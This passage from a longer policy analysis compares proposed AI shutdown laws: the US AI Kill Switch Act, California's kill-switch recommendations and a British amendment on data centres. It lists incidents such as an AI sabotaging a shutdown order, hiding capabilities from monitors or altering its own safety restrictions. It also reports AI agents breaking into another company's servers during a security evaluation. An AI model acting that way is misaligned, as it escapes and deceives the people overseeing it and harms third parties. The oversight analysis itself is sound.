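The revenue condition is also ambiguous for new models. If the $500 million has to come from the particular system, the bill would not cover a model in its first year, because the model had no revenue the year before. Fable 5 would therefore not have been covered in June 2026. If a company can meet the threshold with combined revenue from all its expensive models, Fable 5 would probably have been covered. The secretary could settle the question when updating the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days and every year after that.

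Within the same 90 days, the secretary would have to require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop the model from producing outputs;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, says that developers would have to be able to throttle their systems and that the bill would establish a framework of graded responses. Under the bill's text, the secretary would only have to consider requiring these. Companies would have to be able to stop a dangerous system, but unlike Articles 20 and 26(5) of the AI Act, the bill would not require them to stop it without an order.

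### Which incidents count

The secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
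- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own parameters.

Only the item on deaths and damage has a threshold of harm. Under a literal reading of the bill, a programming agent hiding a mistake from its monitoring software would be a covered incident, even if nobody suffered a loss. The secretary would have wide discretion over which of these events to act on.

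The definition is otherwise narrow, excluding anything that happens within red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing. Lieu's office cites the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for the bill, but OpenAI's agents began that attack during a security evaluation. An agent that has escaped onto another company's servers is surely no longer in a controlled environment, so the bill should cover it, though a company could argue otherwise. Adding a sentence to the bill that covers agents that leave the test environment would remove the doubt.

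The announcement also claims that the bill addresses the problem behind the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is harder to accept. The secretary probably could not have used the emergency power then, because it requires an incident that has already occurred. Researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody had reported deaths, large losses or a loss of control.

### Orders, appeals and penalties

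An emergency order would proceed in these steps:

1. The secretary consults the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The secretary orders action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. This could range from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system.
3. As soon as practicable, the company preserves the model's parameters and operating data, tells users and operators about the order where it can, and confirms that it has carried the order out.
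4. The secretary verifies this through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, and reports to Congress on the incident.

The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill does not mention the court suspending the order, although federal appeals courts can normally suspend an agency's order during review.

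The duty to keep the parameters preserves evidence for investigators. The checks after an order are also stronger than the sworn statements the FTC mainly relied on when it ordered companies to delete models.

A company that broke the law's general duties could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed an emergency order up to $20 million a day. For a company that just meets the $500 million threshold, the higher fine is about 15 times its average daily revenue from the technology. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model takes in over $20 million a day, so it could lose more by shutting down than by paying the fine. The attorney general could also ask a federal court to enforce compliance, which would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

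### Testing under the bill

The AI Kill Switch Act does not require a company to test its stop mechanism before an emergency. The bill requires companies only to "maintain a technical capability", although Digital Policy Alert (2026) files it under "design and testing standards" and describes its instrument as a performance monitoring requirement. The audit takes place after a company has confirmed that it carried out an order.

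CISA might be able to fill the gap by writing drills into its rules, arguing that nobody can maintain a capability without checking it. It could also use its powers to investigate and demand documents. The bill requires CISA to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns, which could recommend a schedule of drills. But CISA would have 180 days to publish those standards and only 90 to issue the binding rule, so companies might have to build their mechanisms before seeing the standards.

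Another clause weakens the incentive to test. Under the bill, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose a company's shutdown script has missed one group of servers for a year, and the company discovers this only when the secretary orders a shutdown. If it then takes three weeks to fix the script, the company could argue that it has broken no law, although the model kept running during that time.

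If software develops one hidden fault every two years on average, as assumed earlier, an untested shutdown mechanism has about a 78% chance of being broken after three years. Congress could address this cheaply by requiring companies to run drills at fixed intervals and after major changes, and to report the results to CISA. It could then limit the 30-day allowance to defects that a company finds in a drill, which would give companies an incentive to look for them.

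### Other proposals in Congress

A Senate draft would let the government intervene earlier. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and a clause overriding state AI laws. Blocking a model before release harms customers less than shutting it down later, because none of them depend on it yet, but it would not help with a fault that appears only in use.

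On 19 November 2026, House members Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports from leading developers, and would give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, this wording would let officials act before any incident has occurred. However, someone would have to judge how serious and immediate a danger is, and the published outline does not state what evidence would be enough.

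The updated FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, would create an Office of AI Security, give independent verification organisations access inside AI companies, and introduce civil penalties for near misses. Bureau of AI advises companies to prepare by testing how long each system takes to disable and what else fails as a result. An inspector could watch such a test, which would provide better evidence than the company's own report.

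None of these proposals is law. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported in mid-September that the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone. The AI Kill Switch Act is H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the next Congress want stronger regulation, but that any bill has to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The AI Kill Switch Act has sponsors from both parties, though, and Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability.

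### California

California's legislature passed a bill with a shutdown duty, SB 1047, two years before Congress considered such a duty. The bill would have required developers, before training a very large model, to have a way to fully shut it down, and outside auditors would have checked their compliance. The duty would not have covered copies outside the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost without considering how people used them.

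California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but it does not require a stop mechanism. Newsom returned to the idea after the incidents of summer 2026. On 18 September, he ordered a state agency to convene experts and produce recommendations within two months (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). The recommendations were to cover, among other subjects, a kill switch for the most advanced models, which an independent organisation would have to confirm repeatedly was working.

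That was closer to a proof test than anything in the AI Kill Switch Act. Earlier in September, California had also created a framework for the organisations that could do the checking, when Newsom signed SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors.

The recommendations appeared on time, on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

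Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story, reports that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself, and that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. A demonstration is much better evidence than a written protocol, but one success before launch would be weak evidence that the mechanism still works two years later. The legislature should therefore keep September's requirement for ongoing verification when it turns the recommendations into a bill.

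The law should also specify who chooses the auditor. Rif Saurous of the evaluation group METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies keep working with them. The experts suggest that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. An auditor that does not depend on the company for its next contract could more easily report a failed shutdown drill.

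The recommendations are not yet binding. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, wanted Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. A federal law could still override whatever California passes. The Senate's September draft would have done so, while Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as a minimum that states may exceed.

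### The British amendment

The British proposal would place the duty on data centres. Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled it as amendment NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independents. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* would allow regulations empowering the secretary of state to direct the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems that it uses or deploys.

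The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale. The minister could act before the worst harm had happened, but could not act against a dangerous model that had not yet compromised any network.

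NC12 is the only one of these texts that expressly requires exercises. If ministers made regulations under it, data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure channel to the government and hold regular emergency exercises to check that they can receive a direction safely and implement it. The exercises would therefore test the telephone numbers and the people, which a developer's partial test could easily miss, as well as the equipment.

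The amendment does not define "regular" or require an outside observer or the publication of results, though the regulations could add those details. An operator that failed to comply would commit an offence. After a shutdown, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

Its controls on the minister are also fairly strong. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of a direction and try to arrange a debate in both houses. If officials closed premises or turned off systems themselves because an operator was breaking the rules, the operator could apply to the High Court. The court could cancel or change the requirements and order compensation, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not mention.

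The main practical weakness is that the exercises cover only data centres. An operator may not know which of its customers' machines are running the dangerous system, and the model's developer could be running other copies in another country. Ministers would get better results if the exercises also included the developer, who can stop the model without shutting down the whole data centre.

The bill itself gives ministers a general power to direct regulated companies when a threat to their networks endangers national security. The government could therefore argue that NC12 is unnecessary. But a general power would not ensure that a data centre had the equipment, secure channel or practice needed to obey a direction.

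### Misuse and damage to users

Objections to these powers are partly about who holds them. According to the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026), the American government could shut down AI "on a whim". This fear has some basis in the broad definitions of concealment and loss of control, and in Judge Lin's finding that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. An official could use a real but minor incident to justify shutting down a company that had annoyed the administration.

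Supporters can reply that the AI Kill Switch Act requires proportionate action, consultation with two other officials, a report to Congress and court review, and that the government already acts without these safeguards, as it did in June. This is a good reason for a dedicated law, but the bill would leave the export powers in place, so officials could still choose whichever law had fewer conditions. Neither the bill nor NC12 gives an order an expiry date. If orders lapsed after, say, seven days unless a court renewed them, the government could act quickly and a company would not have to argue for its release from a shutdown lasting months.

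TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises a different concern, that businesses would lose a model their own services depend on. A bank could lose its fraud checks because of an incident it had no part in. The AI Kill Switch Act only partly addresses this. The secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and may require companies to prepare a backup or an earlier version. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but the Act does not require the secretary to weigh the harm the shutdown itself would cause. The notice to users may also arrive after the service has stopped.

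Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues in the announcement from Lieu's office that reliable controls would help companies sell AI for more important tasks, much as brakes allow cars to go faster. That is plausible if the controls include steps short of full shutdown and customers have practised working without the system. Customers would have less reason to trust a company that had tested only full shutdown.

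### Copies abroad and slow decisions

No national law reaches every copy of a model. The EU can take a model off its own market, the British amendment targets data centres, and the AI Kill Switch Act binds companies that offer models as a service, but none of these measures can switch off a downloaded copy abroad. Because a handful of companies host the most capable models, an order to one of them could still stop most use of its model worldwide if the model is new and closed. Such an order would not stop people from using stolen parameters or an older model that thousands have already copied, so governments need other defences for those.

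The power to stop a model worldwide also worries other countries, as some European lawmakers' reaction to the June order showed. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the company to notify users where practicable but does not require the secretary to consult any foreign government.

Delay could make even a well-drafted shutdown power ineffective. If an agent broke into one organisation an hour, it could reach 360 before a company had to report it under the 15-day limit in the AI Kill Switch Act, or 48 under the 48-hour limit that California's experts recommend. The secretary would then have to consult two other officials and write an order. Earlier reports would help, but the company can nearly always act first. A duty like the one in Article 20 of the AI Act has the advantage that it does not depend on an official hearing about the problem.

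In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that it is dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Colgan and colleagues, by contrast, object that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. Both criticisms apply to the AI Kill Switch Act. It names a decision-maker but defines the triggers loosely, and it would punish a company for disobeying an order without any prior check that the company could obey.

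Who decides on a shutdown matters less if the law lets different people act at different speeds. A company can suspend its own system within minutes, a minister or agency can compel an unwilling company within hours, and a court can review the order within days. Requiring a judge's approval before any shutdown would protect companies better from abuse, but it would be too slow for an agent that is still spreading. Leaving the decision entirely to the company would be fastest, but it would fail if the company refused, so California's experts would let the state step in after a refusal.
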